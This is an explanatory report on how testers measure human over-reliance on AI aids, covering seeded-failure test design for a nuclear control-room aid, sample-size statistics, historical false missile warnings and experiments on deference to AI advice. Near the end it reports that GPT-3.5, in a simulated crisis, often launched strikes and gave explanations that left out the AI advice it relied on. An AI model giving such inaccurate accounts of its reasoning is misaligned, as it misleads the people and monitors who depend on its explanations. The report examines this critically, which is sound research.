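A person can give the right answer without checking anything, so researchers can also record which files the person opened, how long they spent on them and where they looked. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that little checking with heavy reliance may indicate over-reliance even when the usual measures look fine. These records are particularly useful when the machine is nearly always right, because careful and careless users then get almost the same results.

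Ibrahim and colleagues also explain why the usual measures don't fit language models well. A person may accept one part of an answer and reject another, or change their mind gradually over a long conversation, so there may be no single piece of advice to accept or reject. They suggest measuring how much of the model's text ends up in the final document. One weakness of this measure is that an analyst can reverse a summary's conclusion by deleting the word "not", which hardly changes the text.

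Time spent is also an ambiguous measure. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took an average of 48.5 seconds, compared with 28.9 for people who got only a recommendation, but they were not significantly more accurate. Eye tracking can show that an operator looked at a gauge, but not that the operator understood the reading. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, describes experiments that combine eye tracking with measures of behaviour and trust to test colour-coding for AI answers about nuclear plants.

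### Awareness, workload and trust

Researchers can test situation awareness more directly by asking questions. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they pause a simulation, ask people about its current state, and compare the answers with what was actually happening. In a missile-warning drill, they might ask one question for each part of situation awareness: how many sensors have detected a launch, whether the pattern fits an attack, and what the radars should show next if the attack is real.

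Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, examined 14 reviews covering 38 measurement tools and found the most extensive evidence of validity for SAGAT. Its main drawback is that it interrupts the task. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a training exercise in which questions appeared on military staff's screens twice a day and the exercise resumed only after they had answered. Nobody could pause work like this during a real warning. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* explains the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which asks questions while work continues, but answering them still takes attention. The questions may also prompt people to look at something they would otherwise have ignored. Good awareness does not guarantee a good decision either, since an officer may know that the radars show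 nothing and still believe the model.

Self-ratings of awareness avoid the interruption, but people who have missed something usually don't know that they have missed it.

NASA-TLX is the standard questionnaire for measuring workload. It asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. A low score after a session with an AI aid is hard to interpret, because the aid may have removed tedious work or the person may have stopped checking its output. A single rating at the end of a shift can also miss a few frantic minutes, which may be when a serious error happened.

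Trust questionnaires measure how strongly people agree with statements such as "The system is reliable". One common checklist has 12 items. Another, the Trust in Automated Systems Test, has nine, which cover how well people understand a system and how well they think it performs. The National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) noted that such scales were multiplying and that researchers still had to establish their reliability and validity.

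Even a perfect trust scale would predict behaviour only loosely. An operator with modest trust in a system may still follow it if they have even less confidence in their own judgment, which is why *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes paired questions about trust and self-confidence. People may also have to use a system they distrust because they have no time to do the work themselves. A general rating also cannot show whether someone trusts the machine at the right times. Skitka's students, for example, underestimated their aid's reliability but still followed most of its wrong instructions. Among the dermatologists, stated trust explained only 5.8% of the variation in how much they relied on the AI.

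Trust scores can help explain why people ignore a good system, but they cannot replace observing what people do when a system is wrong.

### Why a better average can hide worse failures

Average accuracy can rise while the most serious errors become more common. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), researchers describe their own experiment, in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient, with and without AI predictions. Participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of more than 100% means they were more concerned about patients who were not in danger than about those who were.

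If every prediction either improved performance by 60% or, when misleading, worsened it by 108%, average performance would improve as long as fewer than about 36% of predictions were misleading. A hospital that looked only at the average could adopt the tool without noticing that misleading predictions made performance worse.

The problem is worse when the errors also differ in severity. Suppose a SOC handles 10,000 alerts, of which 10 involve a new kind of attack on a critical system. The AI is good at routine alerts but misses most of the new attacks, and analysts who have learned to trust it miss more of them than they would without it.

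| | Alerts | Errors without AI | Errors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,990 | 999 | 500 |
| Severe | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Overall accuracy | | 90.0% | 94.9% |

The AI halves the number of routine errors and raises accuracy by almost five percentage points, but it triples the number of severe errors. If a routine error costs $2,000 and a severe one costs $50 million, total losses rise from about $102 million to $301 million.

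AI Frontiers recommends reporting results separately for cases where the AI does well, struggles and fails. Researchers also need to separate errors by severity, which is difficult when severe cases are this rare. A random sample of 200 of these alerts would have about an 82% chance of containing no severe cases, so testers who want to measure errors on severe cases have to plant some in the sample.

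## How a human-factors test is designed and run

Testers who want to know whether people catch a machine's mistakes usually have to plant errors, called seeded failures, because a good system makes too few mistakes to study. A person who catches one error becomes wary of the next, so each participant provides little unbiased evidence, and trained crews are already scarce.

Suppose a company has built an AI aid for nuclear plant control rooms. The aid reads the alarms and instruments, names the most likely fault and recommends a procedure. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), better known as NUREG-0711, already contains detailed rules for testing such an aid. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use it to review control-room designs. Revision 3, from November 2012, is still current, and the NRC's latest guidelines on plant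 displays and controls (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) refer to it. Most of its advice on testing would apply equally well to a warning centre or a SOC.

### The decision at risk

Testers start with a decision that could do serious harm if the machine misled the person making it. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a way to find such decisions while engineers are still designing the system. The engineers chart what the person and the machine each do, mark every point where they exchange information, list the ways each exchange could fail, and trace each failure's causes and effects through the chart.

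In one example, an AI recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into an airport's schedule. The recommendation might keep changing, make no sense to the controller, or take too long to understand. The controller might then ignore the AI from then on, or follow its recommendations without understanding them. A test that seeded only wrong answers would miss these failures, because none of them is a wrong answer.

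For the control-room aid, the testers choose the task of diagnosing a burst steam generator tube. In a pressurised water reactor, thin tubes separate the radioactive water that cools the core from the water that makes steam for the turbine. If a tube bursts, the clearest sign is radiation on the steam side. The NRC gives this diagnosis as an example of a hard one because, if the radiation monitors have also failed, the remaining signs are slight changes in pressure and water level that could have other causes.

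The testers therefore disable the monitors and have the aid diagnose a faulty feedwater valve. That fault would explain the rising water level in one steam generator, but not the falling level on the reactor side. The crew can check the diagnosis by comparing the two levels or asking a chemistry technician to test the water for radioactivity. The crew must have access to some such evidence. Otherwise, following the advice is not a commission error, and the test measures only the aid's performance, not the crew's.

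One scenario is not enough, because a crew that rejected everything the aid said would pass it. The testers write four:

| What happens in the plant | What the aid reports | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A steam generator tube bursts | A faulty feedwater valve | The crew follows the valve procedure (commission error) |
| A cooling-water tank slowly drains | Nothing | The crew does not notice in time (omission error) |
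| A steam generator tube bursts | A burst tube | The crew rejects the diagnosis (detrimental override) |
| Nothing is wrong | Nothing | The crew intervenes needlessly |

A seeded error should resemble the errors the aid makes in practice, or the test will be too easy. The best source of these errors is a list of cases the aid got wrong when its developers ran it without people. The National Academies recommend testing people and AI together in conditions at and beyond the limits of what the AI can handle, where its errors are most likely.

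The aid's errors also have to be rare during the test. If the aid will be right 99 times in 100 at the plant, a session in which it is wrong two times in four will teach crews to distrust it, and they will check its advice more than they would at work. The testers need a long run of correct advice before the first error, which takes up simulator time without producing any data on errors.

The NRC expects each scenario to have a written script that gives the plant's starting state, the timing of every failure, and the answers people outside the control room will give if the crew phones them. In this test the chemistry technician's answer could decide the result, so every crew must get the same answer after the same delay. The NRC also warns against relying on textbook accidents and on scenarios that the designers expect to go well. It wants some runs with heavy workloads, some that change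 suddenly from quiet to busy, and some in which people must monitor an important automatic system.

### Participants and comparison groups

Under NUREG-0711, the participants should be licensed operators, not trainers or engineers, with the same spread of experience and age as the people who will use the system. Members of the design organisation, people from earlier evaluations and crews chosen for their good performance may not take part. The people running the test must not have worked on the design either. Participants do not practise the test scenarios, but they train until their performance stops improving. Without enough training, a crew might follow the aid only because the new displays were unfamiliar, and the testers would mistake this for automation bias.

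The testers then need three groups. One works without the aid, another gets the AI's advice, and another gets exactly the same advice but believes that it comes from a human engineer. Suppose these are the results for the burst tube with the wrong diagnosis:

| Group | Crews that follow the wrong procedure |
|---|---|
| No aid | 10% |
| AI advice | 40% |
| Same advice, attributed to a human | 35% |

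Bad advice raised the error rate by 30 percentage points, but 25 of those points appeared even when the crews thought a person gave the advice. People defer to advisers of all kinds, and without the human-attributed group the testers would have blamed the whole increase on automation bias. Warning crews about the weaknesses of AI would therefore address only a small part of the problem, and requiring someone to check any diagnosis independently would probably do more. If the human-attributed group had made the error only 15% of the time, the warning would look much more useful.

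The comparison works only if the crews believe what they are told about who is advising them. They will soon doubt that the adviser is a human engineer if four polished paragraphs arrive in two seconds, so the testers may have to delay and shorten the AI's advice in both groups. They also have to give both groups the same figure for the adviser's past accuracy. Even then, crews may feel that a human adviser shares the blame for a mistake and that software does not, and the testers can't entirely remove that difference. They should also run the correct diagnosis in all three groups, because a label that makes people accept more bad advice may also make them accept more good advice.

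### The first-failure effect

After participants catch the aid in an error, they may check its output more or ignore it entirely. Because of this change, called the first-failure effect, each participant may provide only one clean observation of how people treat an aid they have never seen fail.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort a result. An aid gives each of 100 crews two wrong diagnoses. On the first, 40 crews follow the bad advice and 60 catch it. The 60 are now alert, and 10% of them follow the second wrong diagnosis. The 40 that noticed nothing trust the aid as much as before, and 40% of them follow it. In total, 22 crews follow the second wrong diagnosis, compared with 40 for the first.

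| | Crews misled | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| First error | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Second error | 6 + 16 = 22 of 100 | 22% |
| Both combined | 62 of 200 | 31% |

If the aid fails only once a year at the plant, the crew will usually be in the same state when it fails as the test crews were before the aid's first error, so the 40% figure is the relevant one and the 31% average is too optimistic. Dropping every crew that has caught an error does not solve the problem, because it leaves the crews most easily misled.

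Skitka's students followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong instructions, but the average alone doesn't show whether their behavior changed during the test, such as whether they followed the first wrong instruction more readily than the sixth.

The simplest solution is to place the main seeded failure late in the session, after plenty of good advice, and to count only that one. Later seeded failures can still help show whether crews go on to reject good advice. If the testers want clean observations of both a wrong diagnosis and a missed alert, they have to show half of the crews the wrong diagnosis first and the other half the missed alert first, which halves the number of clean trials for each.

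NUREG-0711 only partly addresses the problem of crews coming to expect errors. The NRC excludes pilot-test participants from the main test and wants the order of the scenarios to differ between crews. Varying the order stops one scenario from always coming last, but a crew that has already caught an error is still wary in later scenarios.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose that eight crews each face one wrong diagnosis and all eight catch it. The observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate could be a good deal higher. If the true rate is m, the chance that n independent crews all catch the error is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which that chance falls to 5%:

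upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean trials with no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Even if all eight crews in a test catch the system's error, the system could still mislead almost a third of crews. If it misled 20% of crews, there would be a 17% chance that all eight caught the error. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 trials without a miss, and few organisations can spare 59 crews.

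Running each crew several times adds less information than the number of results suggests. Eight crews that each do eight runs produce 64 results, but a careful crew will be careful in most of its runs. If the correlation between runs by the same crew is 0.2, the 64 results carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and with no misses the upper bound on the miss rate is about 11%. The calculation also assumes no first-failure effect, which would make the later runs look better than they should.

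A rule that allows no misses will reject some good systems. A system with a true miss rate of only 1% has a 45% chance of at least one miss in 59 trials. Allowing one miss in 93 trials gives the same assurance that the rate is below 5% and cuts the chance of wrongly failing that system to 24%. The testers have to choose between these rules before they see the data.

Comparing groups can take even more people. In the three-group example, the AI and human labels produced error rates of 40% and 35%. Testers would need almost 1,500 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 40% and 15%, they would need about 50 in each group. Most full control-room tests are too small for either comparison.

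Small tests are still worth running because they are good at finding large faults. If a display misleads half of all crews, a test with eight crews has a 99.6% chance of including at least one that is misled. However, eight crews are too few to show that an error is rare.

### Running the test and judging the result

Before the main test, the testers run a pilot with different participants to find scenarios that don't work and measurements that aren't being recorded. In the main test, every crew hears the same briefing. According to the NRC, participants can distort a result by wanting a particular outcome, trying to give the testers what they seem to want, guessing what the test is comparing, or working harder because someone is watching. Test staff can also distort it by giving away the answer with a look or a remark.

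Tests of automation bias are especially vulnerable to participants guessing their purpose, because an operator who suspects that the aid is about to fail will check everything. The briefing therefore should not say that the study is about AI errors. It also must not exaggerate the aid's reliability, because that would create the trust the testers want to measure. Testers can avoid both problems by giving participants the same description of the aid that its real users will get.

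The simulator logs every action, and cameras record what the crew says. The debriefing covers what these records can't show. A crew may have chosen the right procedure by luck, or one operator may have doubted the diagnosis and said nothing because the supervisor sounded certain. The testers should ask what each person believed at the time before revealing what was wrong, since people who know the answer tend to remember having suspected it. They should also ask whether anyone had guessed that the error was deliberate. After that, they have to disclose the seeded failures and the fictional engineer so that nobody goes back to work with false beliefs about the real aid. They also have to ask the crew not to reveal any of this to colleagues who haven't taken the test.

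Under NUREG-0711, the company has to say in advance which measures it will use to decide whether the design passes and which it will use only to help explain the result. It has to justify the threshold for each measure, which can come from an engineering requirement, the performance of an existing control room, the record of many earlier systems, or expert judgement. In the tube scenario, the pass mark could be that every crew isolates the leaking steam generator within the time assumed in the plant's safety analysis. Measures of workload and situation awareness would help explain a failure.

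Setting the threshold beforehand matters because any failure can be explained away afterwards. If two crews in eight follow the bad advice, someone will say that one was tired and the other had an unusual supervisor. The NRC's rules leave little room for such excuses, because the company must resolve any problem revealed by a pass/fail measure before the design is accepted. The company must also allow a margin because performance varies more in real operation than in tests, and it must record the test's limitations. One limitation the NRC mentions is that the test involves no conflict between production and safety. Shutting down a simulated reactor loses no production, so crews may be more willing to do it than they would be at work.

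### Where to run it

The setting determines how many observations the testers can collect and how closely the work they observe resembles the real job. The ratings here are rough.

| Setting | Realism | Cost | Number of observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey with written scenarios | Low | Very low | Hundreds or thousands |
| Small simulator | Moderate | Moderate | Tens or hundreds |
| Full-scope simulator | High | High | Usually a few crews |
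| Exercise | High, especially for teams and chains of command | Very high | Often one or two of each key decision |
| Seeded checks in live work | Highest | Low per check, once the system is in place | Hundreds a year or more |

A full-scope simulator is a working replica of a control room driven by a model of the whole plant. It is the right place to test whether a crew can recover from a bad diagnosis in time, but not to compare the AI and human labels, which takes far more people. A survey could make that comparison cheaply, but a written scenario shows the reader the evidence, so it misses the errors that come from not looking for it.

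Realistic tests can also expose problems unrelated to accuracy. The National Academies describe an AI system that detected diabetic eye disease about as accurately as human specialists under controlled conditions. It proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons the developers found only when they tried it there.

An exercise covers parts of the work that a simulator leaves out, such as whether a warning officer with doubts can persuade a general. But it may produce only one decision the testers want to study, and so many people contribute to that decision that its cause is hard to establish.

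Seeded checks in live work come closest to the real job. Airport security software already inserts images of fictional weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. A SOC could do the same with planted alerts that its AI has marked as harmless. With 20 analysts and one planted alert each per week, it would collect 1,040 observations a year. Nearly all would come from people who had seen such plants before, so they would measure everyday vigilance rather than the reaction to a first failure. As a cheaper supplement, Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how often operators accept the machine's advice.

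Planting errors in live work is risky because an analyst may learn to recognise them, or may dismiss a real intrusion as another test. The software should reveal each planted error as soon as the analyst has responded, before anyone takes a server offline because of it. The danger is far greater in missile warning. In November 1979, data from a test scenario got into NORAD's live computers and appeared to show a large Soviet attack. Planted missile warnings should be used only on a system with no connection to the real one.

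### Established methods

The NRC calls the final test of a control room's equipment, software, procedures and people together integrated system validation. The simulator has to match the plant closely, including its lighting, noise and the delay before a reading reaches the screen. According to an earlier NRC report on the method, inferring real performance from test performance requires four kinds of validity: the simulator must represent the system, the measures must represent performance, the test design must be sound, and the statistics must support the conclusion. The method is strong on the first three. With only a handful of crews, the statistics are weak for rare errors, so the case for the control room's design has to rest partly on how demanding the scenarios were and on why each crew acted as it did.

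A final test also comes late, when changes are expensive. Idaho National Laboratory argues for evaluations throughout the design process, particularly early on. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, later NRC staff guidance in *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) lets reviewers adjust the depth of their reviews to a design's novelty, importance for safety and demands on people.

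The NRC's Human Performance Test Facility gives up some realism for more control. The NRC started it because much of its guidance on human factors rested on research from other fields, such as aviation and defence. It has sites at the NRC's headquarters in Maryland and at the University of Central Florida. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues explain in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* that real operators can reach a good outcome in many ways, which makes their performance hard to compare. The researchers therefore put one participant in a crew of three and have two members of their own team play the others from a script. They also remove the plant's physics from the simulation so that every participant sees the same events.

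For participants without nuclear training, the experimenters cut the number of controls on the panels by 43% and use only simple tasks, such as checking a reading, spotting an abnormal one or operating a control. In an earlier study, former operators reported workloads similar to those of novices, with some differences in detail. That result supports using novices to study workload, but it does not show that they are as good as operators at noticing a wrong diagnosis, which depends much more on knowing the plant.

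Watkins and colleagues compared two levels of automation in a simulated emergency, a loss of all AC power. In one, the system carried out procedure steps when the participant consented. In the other, it went ahead unless the participant intervened. The second did not consistently reduce workload, and it increased workload in some of the simpler tasks. It sped up responses in some situations but not in others, and trust did not differ significantly between the two. Participants who expected automation to be perfect had higher workloads and more variable performance. These results are a reason to test an aid before assuming it will free up an operator's attention. But because the other two crew members follow a script, this design can't show whether a real colleague would have caught the participant's mistake or talked the participant into it.

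The Pentagon has separate guidance for operational and developmental testing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in effect since 9 December 2024, sets out procedures for the operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In operational tests, typical users work with a system under realistic conditions. The department's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook from February 2025, covers developmental testing, which takes place while engineers can still change the design. It lists human-systems integration, human-machine teaming and calibrated trust among the critical things to test, partly to avoid costly rework. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability, so testing it means recording what people do when the system is right and when it is wrong.

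In 2022, before either document, the National Academies criticised the department's practice of running developmental tests and then operational ones. They judged this sequence reasonable for software that always behaves the same way but unsustainable for AI that changes with every update. They recommended tests with users before each update, especially if it affects what people see or how the system behaves, and tests of how easily users can anticipate and detect unexpected behaviour. This would be difficult if each round needs 59 crews who have never seen the system fail. A practical compromise would be to repeat a small set of seeded failures after every update and run the full test only when an update changes the advice itself.

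Joint Activity Testing most directly addresses the problem of averages hiding bad failures. Its developers measure how people perform across a range of cases, from those where the AI is very right to those where it is very wrong, and report results for each part of the range separately. Their study of nursing students and nurses, described in the previous section, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, with a summary in AI Frontiers. Participants rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10 under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with AI notes highlighting relevant vital signs, and with both.

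Adding the notes, which showed the nurses the relevant evidence, to the predictions did not significantly change the gains from accurate predictions or the larger losses from misleading ones. The notes alone had a similar but weaker effect. The AI also struggled with some cases that the nurses found easy on their own, and its misleading predictions on those cases led them to mistake emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Testing the AI and the nurses separately would have suggested that each could make up for the other's weaknesses.

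The developers conclude that the AI changed how the nurses thought, and that the nurses were not simply being lazy or handing over the decision. The design supports only part of that. Comparison with a group that had no AI shows that the predictions caused the change in performance. However, no group received the same predictions from a supposed human colleague, so the study can't show how much of the change depended on the predictions coming from a machine. The developers also say that experience does not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes, but with a dozen licensed nurses, the study could have detected only a very large difference between them and the students.

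Joint Activity Testing is slower and more expensive than automated tests of an AI alone, and its developers are writing software and a guide to make it easier. Someone testing the control-room aid could use its main idea with little extra work, by seeding several wrong diagnoses that range from nearly right to badly wrong and giving each crew a different one first.

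## Missile warning, air defence and nuclear crises

Nobody can run a controlled test of a real nuclear alarm, so the evidence on automation bias in this work comes from a handful of incidents and from experiments on people who mostly do other jobs. The incidents are too few to give an error rate, but they are useful for working out what evidence each crew had besides the machine's output and whether the crew used it.

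### What the crews could check

The most realistic false warning came on 9 November 1979, when a software simulation of a Soviet missile attack appeared on live warning displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon's command centre. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that a military aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report about 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president when he was told in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story, so the numbers and timings are less certain than the alert.

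GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, attributed the alarm to test data that had accidentally entered the working system, but how it got there remained unexplained. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force's chief of staff that months of testing had failed to reproduce the fault, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

The false warnings of June 1980 were easier to disbelieve than the one the previous November, when a single source fed every screen an attack designed to look real. In June the counts jumped around randomly and differed between command posts. At one point, according to the U.S. Department of Defense memo to Carter, the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already. The response was also smaller. NORAD launched no fighters, and the president's aircraft taxied into position but did not take off.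 NORAD may have learned from November, but a believable error is also harder to dismiss. Kahn and colleagues point out in their West Point study that AI errors are often plausible, so they are more likely to resemble the November error than the June ones.

In both years, the decisive evidence was sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. According to Hart and Goldwater, in 1980 the satellites and the main radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent data straight to all four major command posts, so officers at SAC and the Pentagon could compare NORAD's count with what the sensors had detected. The radars that would first pick up intercontinental missiles reported only to NORAD, so the other command posts had only the satellites as a direct check on a warning of such an attack.

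The officers also had plenty of practice at doubting the system. They held nearly seven routine conferences a day between January 1979 and June 1980, and NORAD said its own equipment also sent out false data two or three times a year. An AI that filtered out most false indications would make the watch much easier but would also take away this practice.

SAC sent bomber crews to their aircraft even when it knew the warning data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape. The order therefore did not mean that SAC believed the warning. When the fault recurred on 6 June, as NORAD was trying to reproduce it, SAC again had the crews start their engines, but it ended the alert after 17 minutes, compared with 33 for the earlier one. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the outcome could have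 been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. During a test, the sensors would have detected real launches, and the officers would have had more reason to believe the false ones.

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who received a false alarm in September 1983, had less evidence to judge by. According to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), a malfunction indicated that US missiles were on their way, and only his doubts prevented a retaliatory launch. The claim about his doubts is probably too strong, because his job was to report warnings to superiors, who would have made the decision. Petrov later said that the system had reported just five missiles, and that a real first strike would have involved far more. He was judging how an enemy would behave, without a reading from a second sensor,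 and the same reasoning would not have helped him reject a false report of several hundred missiles.

Patriot crews in 2003 had very little evidence with which to check the software's classifications independently. In their comparison of Patriot and Aegis, Kahn and colleagues report that Patriot's software classified an aircraft by its location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to the friend-or-foe query. A crew identifying the aircraft manually would have used the same information. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the shootdowns partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and its friend-or-foe equipment. Such failures could mislead a careful crew as well as the software.

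The Army had also done little to encourage its crews to check the system's output. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, training emphasised rote drills over judgement, and Patriot had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. Kahn and colleagues treat the shootdowns as automation bias, and the training and default mode make that plausible. But a commission error requires contrary evidence that the crew could have used. Much of the evidence available here came from the equipment that had failed, so better-motivated crews might have made the same mistake.

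In 1988, the crew of the Vincennes misread accurate data and shot down an Iranian airliner. The official account only partly supports Kahn and colleagues' claim that Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian, which would make the shootdown an example of people rejecting good machine advice. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in an endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that Aegis had collected accurate sensor data. But he added that the Navy had never presented Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, which was up to the crew.

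The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that fighters also used. An operator queried the aircraft and picked up a military transponder code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The code may have come from another aircraft, because the operator's equipment was set to the area around the airfield and did not automatically follow the airliner. The operator reported the aircraft as an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the ship's combat information centre challenged the identification. About 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, another crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending. It was climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. Three others also believed it was descending, though perhaps not independently.

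The ship's own altitude data was evidence that the airliner was not descending. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending* quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying that the frigate USS Sides and Dubai's control tower had both reported the same. The captain had less than five minutes to gather and compare such reports while directing a battle. The chairman thought the altitude error probably did not change the outcome, because the aircraft was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. But the chairman was defending US forces and put most of the blame on Iran, so this judgement is not neutral.

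The Vincennes incident is weak evidence of algorithm aversion, since the crew had no correct machine identification to reject. It looks more like the narrowing of hypotheses that Stein describes among users of automated advice, except that a person made the initial misidentification. Once the crew had called the aircraft an F-14, few people looked for other explanations.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

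In June 1980 the officers could see that the sensors had detected no missiles. A model that weighs dozens of indicators and reports a probability is harder to refute, because no single reading contradicts it outright. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment in which 113 people faced this problem.

Each participant read five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. Every crisis came with 25 early-warning indicators, and participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack and to decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched. Two of the three groups also saw risk assessments, which Tao had written to suit the experiment but presented as the work of a language model trained on military data.

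In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI estimated a 67% chance of attack and recommended a preemptive strike. The AI had been reliable in all four earlier crises for one group, but for another it had failed once, giving an unreasonably high estimate in a low-risk crisis. The counts in brackets are calculated from Tao's percentages and the total of 113.

| Group | Share who launched a preemptive strike |
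|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% (3 of 34) |
| AI with no earlier failure | 31.4% (11 of 35) |
| AI with one earlier failure | 9.1% (4 of 44) |

Participants with the reliable AI were more than three times as likely to launch as those with no AI, and they gave significantly higher estimates of the risk. All 25 indicators were on the page, so this result, like the 13-state study of clinicians, is further evidence that people can defer to a machine even when they don't have to search for contrary evidence.

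Their confidence in the AI was based on four correct assessments. A warning officer who had used a system for years would have a much longer record to judge it by, and would probably trust it more.

Across all the scenarios, participants tended to launch once their own estimate of the risk passed about 61%. The AI's estimate of 67% was slightly above that threshold, so anyone who adopted it would have passed the threshold too, whereas an equally misleading estimate of 50% might have caused few extra launches. The AI also explicitly recommended a strike, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the estimate.

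Participants who had seen the AI fail launched at almost the same rate as with no AI, so Tao suggests showing operators simulated failures in training. But these participants had already seen the kind of error the AI made in the final crisis, where all its advice was wrong. The experiment therefore does not show whether they would also have rejected a correct warning, a mistake that could be just as serious in missile warning.

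The groups were small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 19% to 48% for the 31.4% and about 3% to 23% for the 8.8%. The experiment is decent evidence that the AI increased launches, but it gives only a poor estimate of the size of the increase. Tao lists other limits: 68% of participants reported no significant relevant expertise, only one scenario tested the response to bad advice, and no group received the same assessment from a supposed human analyst.

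Tao thinks the effect in a real crisis could be larger or smaller. Leaders might be more careful when the missiles are real, and more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they would also be under far more stress, and might face thousands of indicators instead of 25. An officer can read 25 indicators in under two minutes. With thousands, the officer would have little choice but to rely on a summary.

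Tao also ran the experiment on two OpenAI language models, with ten runs per condition. In the final crisis, neither model launched without AI advice. With the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in 90% of runs and GPT-4 in 40%. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 did not mention the AI's advice as a reason and described the indicators themselves as high-risk. Both models are obsolete, so the launch rates are a poor guide to how current models would behave. The misleading explanations are still relevant when one model is used to check another. If the second model was given the first one's verdict, its agreement is not independent evidence, even if its explanation refers only to the original data.

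### Civilians and cadets identifying aircraft

Two larger studies used a simpler task, and both compared AI advice with human advice. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten test rounds, each with a limit of seven or ten seconds.

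In most test rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change it. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training, and they also randomised whether the advice was right. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

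People with some background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge, familiarity and experience, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and those with more knowledge judge better when to rely on it.

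The data support the curve better than the explanation. Switching includes changes from wrong answers to right ones, so a group that switches more often is not necessarily over-relying on the AI. The sample also included few real experts, as only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background used the AI's advice more accurately, at nearly 70% compared with about 50% for those with less. This is more direct evidence that background helps, but it does not show that a course in AI would have the same effect.

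When the researchers described the adviser as well tested, participants changed their answers most often after advice from a human, but when the adviser was described as still in testing, they did so more often after advice from an AI. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got every round wrong.

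In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Their main comparison covered only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

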